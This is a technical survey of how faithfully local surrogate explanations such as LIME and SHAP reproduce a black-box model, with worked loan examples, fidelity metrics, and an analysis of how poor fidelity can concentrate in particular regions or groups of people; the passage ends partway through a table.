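# How the Local Fidelity of Surrogate Explanations Varies Across Input Space and Between Groups of People

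## How a local surrogate explains one prediction

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input, so that a person can see what drove one prediction. The complicated model might take a loan applicant's income and debts and return a probability of approval. The surrogate is usually a short weighted sum, in which income might raise the result and debt lower it. The complicated model is called a "black box" because the method that builds the surrogate uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The model's inner workings are sometimes secret, and sometimes open but unhelpful. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) observe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that even someone who can read every parameter of a deep neural network will struggle to follow a prediction through them, because there are so many.

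A major reason to explain single predictions after training is to catch models that score well for bad reasons. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a 2015 case in which a model predicting death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients fastest. Looking at explanations of a few predictions would probably expose this flaw, which accuracy figures would not. There is also a legal reason. The European Union's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, refers to a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, though lawyers dispute how binding that is.

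Surrogates for whole models go back at least to the 1990s. Local surrogates date from 2016, when *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any black box. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier's predictions relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", and its accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. In another test, Ribeiro et al. deliberately trained a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) still counts LIME among the most prominent model-agnostic methods.

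### The objective

LIME chooses its explanation of an input $x$ by solving

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

- $f$ is the black box. For a classifier, $f(z)$ is the probability it gives to one class at the input $z$.
- $G$ is the family of candidate surrogates, here linear models, and $g$ is one member of it.
- $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of a perturbed input $z$, which falls as $z$ gets further from $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, the setting that fixes how fast the weight falls.
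- $L$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$. It is the weighted squared error $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$ over all the perturbed inputs, where $z'$ is a version of $z$ that people can read, such as a list of which words are present.
- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

The argmin picks the $g$ with the smallest total. In the 2016 paper, $\Omega$ is zero for a surrogate with at most $K$ non-zero weights and infinite for any other. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so the paper's algorithm first picks $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

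The surrogate $g$ does not have to be linear. In *FAT Forensics*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019) treat the procedure as a set of replaceable parts (a readable representation, a sampler, the black box's predictions, a weighting and a surrogate) and give an example that uses a decision tree as the surrogate.

### LIME on a table of data, step by step

The 2016 paper describes LIME for text and images. The software added a version for tables, where each row is a case and each column is a feature, along with most of the settings people use. DepScope's *lime* page gives the latest release as 0.2.0.1, from June 2020, so the defaults have not changed for more than six years. By default, the package works as follows.

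1. It cuts every continuous feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. The explanation then concerns ranges ("income between 45 and 60") and not raw values.
2. It draws 5,000 perturbed inputs. For each feature separately it picks a bin at random, in proportion to the training data in it, and then a value inside that bin.
3. It queries the black box at every perturbed input and records the probability.
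4. It recodes each perturbed input as ones and zeros, with a one wherever a feature falls in the same bin as the explained input, and gives each row a weight according to how many zeros it has.
5. It selects at most ten features and fits a ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg find that with 5,000 points the default penalty makes virtually no difference.
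6. It returns the coefficients, largest first. It also returns the surrogate's own prediction for the explained input and an R² score, the share of the black box's variation over the perturbed inputs that the surrogate reproduces. R² is one of several ways to measure fidelity.

Step 2 draws the perturbed inputs from the whole data distribution, regardless of the applicant's position, so locality enters only through the weights. This holds even with the bins switched off, when the LIME package's documentation describes sampling from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the feature data, unless the user turns on "sample_around_instance", which is off by default. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) also describes the sampling as independent of the explained instance. The 2016 paper instead describes perturbing the instance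 itself, by deleting some of its words or greying out patches of the image. Step 2 also draws each feature separately, so the sample loses any correlation between features such as income and debt.

LIME's default kernel width is 0.75√d, where d is the number of features, according to the package's source file *lime tabular*. The 2016 paper has no such rule; its experiments set the hyperparameters by cross-validation. Published accounts of the default differ. Laugel and colleagues give the package's formula, Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the square root, and Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, give a flat 0.75. For ten features, the three versions come to 2.37, 2.74 and 0.75. The flat figure may come from an older version of the package, since release 0.1.1.17 began to scale the default by the number of columns, according to Safety CLI's *Lime* changelog.

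In the same file, the package takes the square root of the paper's kernel, which is equivalent to making the width about 1.4 times larger. When features are binned, the squared distance is the number of features whose bin differs from the applicant's. If k of the d features differ, the weight is exp(−k/(1.125d)). A perturbed input that shares no bin with the applicant therefore still has a weight of exp(−0.89), or 0.41, compared with 1 for a perfect match. This minimum is the same for any number of features.

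According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), binning removes the obvious link between the surrogate's coefficients and the black box's gradient, which is the black box's rate of change at the explained input. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) says that binning before sampling makes the sample look more like the whole data set than like a local neighbourhood, though the weights counteract this.

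### One fit by hand

A black box turns income and debt, both in thousands, into a probability of approval. For an applicant who earns 52 and owes 8, it returns 0.80. The applicant's income bin runs from 45 to 60 and the debt bin from 0 to 10. With two features, the default weights are 1 for a row that matches both bins, 0.64 for one match and 0.41 for none. Here are five perturbed applicants, with the real one on top because the package keeps the original as its first row. The numbers are invented.

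| Row | Income | Debt | Same income bin | Same debt bin | Weight | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 52 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| A | 48 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| B | 57 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| D | 75 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| E | 25 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The surrogate has the form a + b·(same income bin) + c·(same debt bin). Leave out the ridge penalty, which matters little with thousands of points but would distort a fit to six. The weighted squared error is smallest when the weighted errors sum to zero over all the rows, over the rows in the applicant's income bin, and over the rows in the applicant's debt bin. That gives three equations:

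$$4.33a + 2.64b + 3.28c = 2.80$$
$$2.64a + 2.64b + 2.00c = 1.91$$
$$3.28a + 2.00b + 3.28c = 2.41$$

The solution is a = 0.25, b = 0.20 and c = 0.36. The applicant would see two bars, one showing that income between 45 and 60 adds 0.20 and the other that debt of 10 or less adds 0.36.

For the applicant, the surrogate gives 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.81, almost exactly the black box's 0.80. It fits the six rows much less well, with a weighted R² of 0.60. The large errors are on C and D. One earns far less than the applicant and the other far more, but both count as "outside the income bin", so the surrogate gives both 0.61. More samples would not fix this. Garreau and von Luxburg derive the values the coefficients converge to, and for a very wide kernel the formula reduces to the black box's average output inside the bin minus its average output outside it. "Income adds 0.20" compares people in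 the applicant's income bin with everyone else, richer and poorer together, and does not show what a small raise would do.

### SHAP and some vocabulary

The other widely used method of this type is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Like LIME, it explains a prediction as a base value plus one contribution per feature. The contributions are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP measures how much the expected prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose the model's average output is 0.55. Knowing only the applicant's income moves it to 0.60, knowing only the debt moves it to 0.70, and knowing both moves it to 0.80. Income adds 0.05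 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.075. Debt adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.175. The two contributions sum to 0.25, the difference between the average output and the prediction.

Lundberg and Lee call this exact match at the explained input "local accuracy". LIME does not guarantee it, as the 0.81 above illustrates. Lundberg and Lee also prove that a LIME-style regression yields Shapley values if one drops the penalty and changes the weights. The new weights are largest for perturbed inputs that keep nearly all of the original features or nearly none, so they do not measure closeness as LIME's weights do.

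Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They attribute such disagreement largely to assumptions that users rarely see. For LIME, they single out the assumption about which neighbourhood counts as local.

A decision boundary is the set of inputs where a classifier's output switches from one class to the other. If the lender approves at a probability of 0.5 or more, the boundary is the curve of income and debt pairs where the model returns exactly 0.5. A linear surrogate's boundary can only be a straight line.

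A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, used to compare how a system treats different groups. Sokol and colleagues check group fairness by splitting a data set on one feature and computing the same performance measure for each part. The same method works for measuring the quality of explanations.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), measures how well a score separates two classes. It is the chance that a random member of the positive class scores higher than a random member of the negative class, with ties counting half, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. When AUROC is used to measure fidelity, the black box's decisions serve as the truth and the surrogate's outputs as the scores. In the table above, the black box approves four rows and refuses C and E, which gives eight pairs of an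 approved and a refused row. The surrogate ranks six pairs correctly, ties on one (D against C) and gets one wrong (B against C), for an AUROC of 6.5/8, or 0.81. Laugel and colleagues score LIME this way on points drawn from a small ball around the explained input.

### The same settings for everyone

A lender that adopts LIME will normally use the same bins, kernel width and limit on features for every applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the explained input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the faithfulness of each explanation and showing it to the user. In their own test, on classifiers simple enough for the truly important features to be known, LIME recovered an average of more than 90% of those features across the test set. LIME could reach that average with near-perfect explanations for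 most people and poor ones for the rest, and the bar charts for the good and poor explanations would look much the same.

Poor explanations may be more common for some groups of people than for others, which would make them a problem of fairness as well as quality control. Groups differ in their incomes, debts and medical histories, so they occupy different parts of the input space, and the black box may be close to linear in one part and sharply curved in another. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that the fairness of explanations needs study in its own right. For local surrogates, this means studying where in the input space the simple model fails to describe the black box, and whether the people in those regions share a protected attribute.

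## What it means for a surrogate to be faithful

A local surrogate is faithful, or has high fidelity, to the extent that it reproduces the black box's behaviour near the explained input. Researchers measure faithfulness in many ways, and the measures often disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, attribute the disagreement to an incomplete concept of faithfulness. An explanation can only be accurate about a definite claim, and a list of features with weights does not specify one. For example, "Income adds 0.20" has several possible readings, each of which needs its own test. It could mean that the score would drop by 0.20 if the applicant's income left its bin, that income matters less than debt (which added 0.36), or that income was one of the reasons for the approval.

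The usual tests of a local surrogate check whether it agrees with the model at the explained input, whether it agrees with the model across the neighbourhood, whether it improves on a constant prediction, or whether the explanation identifies the right features.

### Agreement at one point and around it

Point agreement is how closely the surrogate matches the black box at the explained input alone. The loan applicant's surrogate does well, returning 0.81 where the black box returns 0.80. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) scores point agreement as one minus the absolute difference, which gives 0.99 here. Point agreement takes little computation and catches surrogates whose output falls on the wrong side of the approval threshold. But a surrogate that returned 0.80 for every input would get a perfect score for this applicant without explaining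 anything.

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, therefore report point agreement mainly for completeness, and also average the squared difference over inputs around the explained one. This is neighbourhood fidelity. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes it as

$$D_\mu(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mu}\big[(g(Z) - f(Z))^2\big],$$

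where $f$ is the black box, $g$ is the surrogate and $\mu$ is the evaluation distribution, meaning the inputs on which someone checks the surrogate. Lower is better. The square root of $D$ is a typical error in units of probability. For the six rows of the loan example, with LIME's weights as $\mu$, $D$ is 0.022 and the typical error is 0.15, even though the error for the applicant is only 0.01.

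Squaring the differences is convenient, and it also lets us interpret them as extra forecasting loss. Suppose the black box's probability $f$ were exactly right, and someone forecast the surrogate's output $g$ instead. The expected squared error of the forecast would be $(g-f)^2 + f(1-f)$. Even a perfect forecaster would have an expected error of $f(1-f)$, so $(g-f)^2$ is the extra loss from using the surrogate instead of the black box. Burger points out that this interpretation requires the surrogate's output to be a probability, and a linear surrogate can return values below 0 or above 1.

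Other papers use measures similar to $D$. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root mean squared error over 50,000 synthetic inputs within a fixed radius. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) averages absolute differences, which puts less weight on a few large errors. The choice of $\mu$ probably matters more than either of these differences. Plumb and colleagues scale every feature to a standard deviation of one and evaluate on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, while Amparore and colleagues use noise on the scale of the whole training set. The same surrogate could have excellent fidelity under the first distribution and poor fidelity under the second.

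One can also measure fidelity by counting how often the surrogate and the black box choose the same class, but this ignores how far apart their probabilities are. With a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreement, while outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement. The REVEL paper notes that most inputs near the explained one will also belong to its class. If 98% of them do, a surrogate that always gives that class agrees with the black box 98% of the time.

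Explanations can rank differently depending on whether fidelity is measured with scores or decisions. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, applied LIME to random forests (averages of many decision trees) trained on four medical data sets, and measured point agreement both ways.

| Data set | Agreement in probability | Agreement in class |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.832 | 0.538 |
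| Early-stage diabetes | 0.791 | 0.917 |

LIME is more faithful on the retinopathy data by the first measure and far less faithful by the second. The retinopathy forest was only 68% accurate, so it probably gave many patients probabilities close to 0.5, where a modest error is enough to change the predicted class.

Point agreement and neighbourhood fidelity can also conflict. Amparore and colleagues explained a random forest that gave one person a 0.72 probability of being a frequent caffeine user, and kept the four most important of ten features. At that person's own data, SHAP scored 0.949 and LIME 0.78. Across the neighbourhood, SHAP scored 0.375 and LIME 0.762 on the F1 score, which measures agreement on the predicted class (1 is a perfect match). This is roughly what one would expect, because SHAP's contributions add up exactly to the prediction when all of them are kept, but SHAP does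 not fit a model to nearby inputs. Amparore and colleagues also drew the neighbourhood using LIME's own method, which they acknowledge may favour LIME.

### Skill over a constant

An error of 0.01 is impressive if the black box's output swings between 0.2 and 0.8 in the neighbourhood, and unimpressive if the output barely moves. R² takes this into account by dividing the squared error by the variance of the black box's output:

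$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{\mathrm{Var}_\mu(f)}.$$

The variance is the squared error of the best constant prediction, so R² measures how much the surrogate improves on a constant. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no improvement. R² can be negative on new data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that a negative value means a constant would have done better.

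Squared error and R² can give opposite verdicts. Take two regions with invented numbers:

| | Flat region | Steep region |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the black box's output | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Squared error of the surrogate | 0.00008 | 0.004 |
| Typical error | 0.009 | 0.063 |
| R² | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Which region is better explained depends on what the explanation is for. The flat region is better for predicting the black box's output for a similar applicant, because the typical error there is 0.009 rather than 0.063, seven times smaller. The smaller error will also flip fewer decisions when the decision threshold is close by.

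The surrogate captures nine tenths of the variation in the steep region, so it is more useful there for learning which features move the output. In the flat region it captures only a fifth, and its coefficients are a poor guide to what drives the small movements that do occur. An applicant in the flat region may not need the coefficients, though. If the black box returns about 0.10 for everyone nearby, the applicant can learn more from being told that no small change will help, and a constant with a typical error of 0.01 is enough to show that. A bar chart that ranks the features could mislead the applicant.

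If the model's output is mostly flat around one group's inputs and mostly steep around another's, the same surrogates will tend to look more faithful for the first group under squared error and for the second under R². It therefore seems wise to report both metrics.

R² is hard to interpret on its own. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a single linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts Californian house prices. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 for both the middle 80% and the top tenth of the income range, but 0.289 for the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to strong nonlinearity in the network's behaviour there. That may be right, but R² would also fall if the network's predictions varied less among those homes, and the published scores do not distinguish between the two explanations.

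Burger's measure, Target-Model Skill, generalises R² by letting the evaluator choose the reference predictor $r$:

$$\mathrm{TMS}_\mu(g;r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}.$$

If $r$ is the black box's mean output over the evaluation points, this is R² on those points. Burger instead uses the mean output over the points that trained the surrogate. Call the evaluation mean $m$. For any constant $r$,

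$$D_\mu(r,f) = \mathrm{Var}_\mu(f) + (r-m)^2,$$

so a constant reference makes Target-Model Skill at least as high as R², with equality when $r = m$. The two nearly coincide if the fitting and evaluation points come from the same distribution and there are thousands of each.

R² and Target-Model Skill can differ a lot when the evaluation covers only a small part of the neighbourhood. Suppose that in such a part the variance is 0.01, the surrogate's squared error is 0.008, and the black box's mean output is 0.2 away from its mean over the fitting points. R² is 0.2. Target-Model Skill is 1 − 0.008/0.05, or 0.84, because it also counts how well the surrogate captures the difference between outputs in this part and outputs elsewhere. Both numbers are correct, but a reader needs to know which reference each one uses. The reference $r$ could also be, for example, a single linear model of the whole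 population, and Target-Model Skill would then show how much the local fit adds.

### Tests of the named features

Many people use a surrogate only to read off the top few features, never to predict anything. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) uses two tests that are better suited to this use.

The simpler test applies when the black box has its own weights, as logistic regression does. It takes the $k$ most important features by the model's true weights and the $k$ most important in the explanation, and computes the fraction that appear in both. Dai and colleagues set $k$ to 5, so four shared features give a score of 0.8. Their formula picks the largest values, so when weights can be negative, the user has to decide whether to rank by absolute size. Most black boxes have no such weights, so the test can only check an explanation method on easy cases.

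The other test, prediction gap fidelity, works on any classifier that outputs probabilities. It holds the explanation's top five features fixed, adds a little Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) to the others, and records how much the black box's probability changes. Dai and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times and average the absolute change. If the explanation left out only unimportant features, the change should be small.

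The prediction gap depends only on which features are in the surrogate's top five. Multiplying every coefficient by ten leaves the gap unchanged but greatly increases the squared error. In the flat region above, almost any choice of five features would give a small gap, because the black box's output hardly changes when any feature is perturbed. If the data set has only six features, the test perturbs just one.

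The opposite failure is a surrogate that has a small squared error but relies on the wrong feature. Suppose a black box uses income and ignores rent, but rent and income rise together in the evaluation data. A surrogate that puts all its weight on rent will closely reproduce the black box's output. Changing income while holding rent fixed reveals the error, because the black box's output changes and the surrogate's does not.

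Feature tests also disagree with one another. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor. An applicant has both, but an explanation of the approval names only income. If we keep the income and delete everything else, the model still approves, so the explanation passes a test called sufficiency. If we delete only the income, the model still approves because of the guarantor, so the explanation fails a test called comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can conflict with a squared-error measure.

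There is some evidence that fidelity tests are unreliable. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) applied four of them to explanations known to be perfectly faithful, and none gave a perfect score. Two averaged 0.79 and 0.78, with large variation between samples, and a third indicated very low fidelity. One possible cause is the perturbation step, since removing or altering features can create inputs unlike any in the black box's training data.

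Shanklin and colleagues think that deciding what counts as faithful should start from the explanation's use. Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit. The notice has to state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. For that purpose, naming the right factors matters more than predicting the scores of similar applicants. The relevant comparison may not even be local. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the refused applicant with an approved reference profile, which could be far away in input space. A surrogate might describe a flat region of refusals almost perfectly and still not show what separates the applicant from approval. Even with the use specified, Shanklin and colleagues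 find that some of the choices in the Wells Fargo procedure remain unjustified.

### How a good average hides a bad region

Divide the evaluation neighbourhood into regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$ that do not overlap and together cover all of it. Every input falls in exactly one region, so the expected squared error is a sum of one piece per region. Each piece equals the probability of landing in the region times the average error inside it:

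$$D_\mu(g,f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\, D_{\mu(\cdot \mid A_k)}(g,f).$$

Here $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of evaluation inputs in region $A_k$, and $\mu(\cdot \mid A_k)$ is the evaluation distribution restricted to that region. Burger uses this identity to show how a small region can have very poor fidelity without much effect on the total.

Suppose a surrogate's squared error is 0.002 in a region with 90% of the inputs and 0.05 in a region with the other 10%. The overall squared error is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0068. The square roots give typical errors of 0.08 overall, 0.04 in the large region and 0.22 in the small one, so a reader who sees only the overall figure can't tell how large the error is in the small region.

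The identity also limits how large the error in a hidden region can be. Since no term in the sum is negative, a region's error is at most the overall error divided by the region's share of the inputs. With an overall squared error of 0.0068, a region with half of the inputs can have a squared error of at most 0.0136, but a region with 4% of them could have 0.17, or a typical error of 0.41. The limit is weakest for the smallest regions, and the region immediately around the explained input is often one of these. In one of Burger's experiments, that region held 4.3% of the evaluation points and had about twice the average error.

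R² does not break up in this way, and its pooled value can be higher than its value in any single region. For example, suppose we pool the flat and steep regions from the earlier table in equal shares, and the black box's mean output is 0.1 in the flat region and 0.6 in the steep one. The pooled squared error is 0.00204, and the pooled variance is 0.0826, most of it from the difference between the two means. The pooled R² is therefore 0.975, higher than in either region. Most of this score comes from reproducing the difference in average output between the two regions, which may have little to do with explaining any one prediction.

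The regions in the derivation can be any sets that divide up the inputs, including groups of people, and need not be compact areas of input space. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, average the agreement between explanation and black box over all the people in a data set, and warn that this average overstates the quality of explanations for some groups. As with any region, a group with a small share of the data has a small effect on the average.

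### Scoring on points the surrogate has not seen

LIME reports R² on the same perturbed inputs it used to fit the surrogate. Fitting minimizes the error on those inputs, so the score is biased upwards.

A linear model with $d$ coefficients can pass exactly through $d$ points in general position, however the black box behaves between them, so its fidelity score on those points is meaningless. Plumb and colleagues encountered this problem when they used the error of a local linear fit as a training penalty. They note that they needed at least as many samples as features for the penalty to be nonzero.

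The bias shrinks as the number of points grows. If the surrogate is fitted by ordinary least squares with $p$ coefficients and $n$ points, and the part of the black box it cannot capture is treated as random noise with variance $s^2$, the average squared error is about $s^2(1 - p/n)$ on the fitting points and $s^2(1 + p/n)$ on new ones. With ten features and an intercept, $p = 11$, and at LIME's default of 5,000 samples the two errors differ by less than half a percent. At 50 samples, which someone might choose if each query to the black box is slow or costs money, the error on new points is more than 50% higher. Selecting the ten features on the same sample would widen the difference.

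So at the default settings overfitting is usually a minor problem, and the larger one is that the fitting points may be the wrong points for measuring fidelity. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library that includes a version of LIME, warns that a high score can mean the generated data are too easy and uniform, or that most of the examples get very low weights. New points from the same generator would have the same defects. Burger recommends specifying the distribution of inputs the explanation is supposed to cover, then scoring the surrogate on independent points from it, both across the neighbourhood and close to the explained input.

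Comparisons between methods also need a common set of test points. *ABLE* (2025), which introduces a surrogate method of that name, holds out part of each neighbourhood for evaluation, but it tests each rival method on points from that method's own sampling procedure. A method that samples from a neighbourhood that is easier to fit could then get a higher R² without explaining the same predictions any better.

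### Accuracy, plausibility and stability

A surrogate is faithful when it agrees with the black box, even if the black box is wrong. A faithful surrogate of the pneumonia model described earlier would show asthma lowering the risk of death, which accurately describes the model even though it is medically false.

High fidelity does not make the surrogate a good predictor either. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87. A linear surrogate trained to imitate the network reached an R² of 0.92 against the network's outputs. It reached only 0.67 against the actual costs, less than the 0.78 reached by an ordinary linear regression trained directly on those costs.

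Plausibility, meaning whether an explanation makes sense to people, is different from fidelity. The husky classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues identified wolves by the snow behind them, so an explanation that cited the snow would be implausible but faithful. Qureshi and colleagues found considerable overlap between the features that ranked highest in their medical models and the risk factors in the clinical literature, but they treat this as face validity only. An explanation method that always listed the textbook risk factors would pass such a check for any model. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a user study in which people who saw explanations from a bad model became more likely to trust it, even when it was clearly wrong. Asking users whether an explanation is convincing therefore cannot replace measuring its fidelity.

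Papers use "stability" in two senses, one of which is whether repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation. LIME's explanations can differ between runs because it samples at random. Dai and colleagues call this kind of stability consistency, and Amparore and colleagues measure it by how much the sets of features selected in different runs overlap. In their caffeine example, SHAP returned the same features on all 50 runs but still had a low neighbourhood score of 0.375. Agreement between runs shows that sampling noise is small, but a method can still be wrong in the same way every time. Conversely, Burger found that changing how LIME samples its inputs could alter the coefficients with little effect on held-out error.

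Faithfulness can also mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. Plumb and colleagues measure this by the squared change in the explanation across the neighbourhood, and count smaller changes as better. This is reasonable up to a point, since large changes between near-identical applicants suggest a problem. But a method that gave everyone the same coefficients would get a perfect score however the black box behaved. If the black box is $f(x) = x^2$, the slope is 2 at $x = 1$ and 4 at $x = 2$, so a faithful linear explanation has to change between the two.

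## Why linear surrogates fail where the model is nonlinear

A linear surrogate has a single slope, so it cannot match a curve such as x² everywhere. The error depends on how quickly the curve's slope changes and how wide the neighbourhood is. For any smooth black box, a short calculation gives the approximate size of the error.

### The error of the best linear fit

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyses C-LIME, which fits a surrogate by ordinary least squares on perturbed inputs $x+\delta$, where each entry of $\delta$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. C-LIME uses no bins or kernel weights, so $\sigma$ alone sets the size of the neighbourhood. It is simpler than LIME's default procedure, but the same mechanism operates in both.

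Two things describe the black box near $x$:

- The gradient, $\nabla f$, is a list of slopes, one per feature. The slope for income is the change in output per unit of income, for a very small change. $\|\nabla f\|^2$ is the sum of the squared slopes.
- The Hessian, $H$, is a square table of how fast those slopes change. The income–income entry is nonzero if the response to income bends. The income–debt entry is nonzero if the effect of income depends on debt. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $\|H\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries ($\|H\|$ is the Frobenius norm).

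For small perturbations, the output is roughly its value at $x$, plus a slope part, plus a curved part:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i (\nabla f)_i\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j.$$

The surrogate can match the slope part exactly. The curved part takes the same value at $\delta$ and $-\delta$, so it has no linear trend and doesn't affect the surrogate's coefficients. Its average is $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$, because $\delta_i^2$ averages $\sigma^2$ and the product of two different entries of $\delta$ averages zero. The best surrogate therefore uses the black box's slopes as its coefficients and adds this average to its intercept, so its prediction at the explained input is off by the same amount.

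The remaining error is the curved part minus its average. A diagonal entry contributes $\tfrac12 H_{ii}\delta_i^2$, which has variance $\tfrac12\sigma^4 H_{ii}^2$ because the variance of $\delta_i^2$ is $2\sigma^4$. Each pair of features contributes $H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$, with variance $\sigma^4 H_{ij}^2$, or $\tfrac12\sigma^4 H_{ij}^2$ for each of the pair's two entries in the table. These contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The slope part has variance $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. Hence

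$$\text{error at } x = \tfrac12\sigma^2\,|\mathrm{tr}\,H|, \qquad \text{residual variance} = \tfrac12\sigma^4\|H\|^2,$$

$$R^2 = \frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^2\|H\|^2}.$$

The typical error over the neighbourhood is the square root of the residual variance, about $0.7\,\sigma^2\|H\|$, so halving $\sigma$ cuts it to a quarter. R² depends on curvature relative to slope. It can be low because the black box bends sharply, or because the black box is nearly flat and even a slight bend accounts for most of the variation.

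*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* gives an informal lower bound with the same scaling, a constant times $r^2\|H\|$ for a neighbourhood of radius $r$, and concludes that the error of a linear surrogate stays positive even in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood. That is true but sounds worse than it is. The error shrinks faster than the variation in the black box's output, so R² still approaches 1 wherever the gradient is not zero. (LIME's own surrogate can degenerate when the kernel width becomes very small, as Gaudel and colleagues found, and step-shaped models such as decision trees need a separate treatment.)

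### Two features that interact

Take $f = x_1x_2$ with $\sigma = 1$. The slope in each feature equals the other feature's value. The Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and ones off it, so $\mathrm{tr}\,H = 0$ and $\|H\|^2 = 2$ everywhere. The black box has no terms above second order, so the formulas are exact.

At the origin both slopes are zero, and the best linear surrogate is the constant 0. It matches the black box perfectly at the explained input but has an R² of 0. This happens because increasing either feature raises the output as often as it lowers it. Across four perturbed inputs, with each feature at +1 or −1, the output is +1 when the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ match and −1 when they differ. An applicant at the origin would get a blank bar chart, although the output depends entirely on these two features.

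At (3, 0) the slopes are 0 and 3, so the surrogate is $3x_2$, which again matches the black box exactly at the explained input. Its typical error across the neighbourhood is 1, the same as at the origin, but its R² is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The black box is equally curved at both points, and R² is higher at (3, 0) only because the output varies more there.

Point agreement cannot distinguish these two cases because it depends only on the trace. Upward bends in some directions can cancel downward bends in others, as they do here, so the surrogate can match the model at the centre of a neighbourhood that it fits badly overall. A surrogate with a term for the product $x_1x_2$ would fit perfectly.

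### One model at three levels of risk

Logistic regression, the standard model for credit scoring, is linear in the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of approval. A one-unit increase in a feature changes the log-odds by the same amount for every applicant. A linear surrogate fitted to the log-odds would therefore have no error, but LIME normally fits the probability, which is an S-shaped function of the log-odds.

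That curve has slope $p(1-p)$ and second derivative $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. If the perturbations change the log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, the formula becomes $R^2 = 1/(1 + \tfrac12(1-2p)^2)$. The table compares the second-order formulas with exact values from numerical integration.

| Probability at the explained input | R², exact | R², formula | Typical error, exact | Typical error, formula | Error at the input, exact | Error at the input, formula |
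|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
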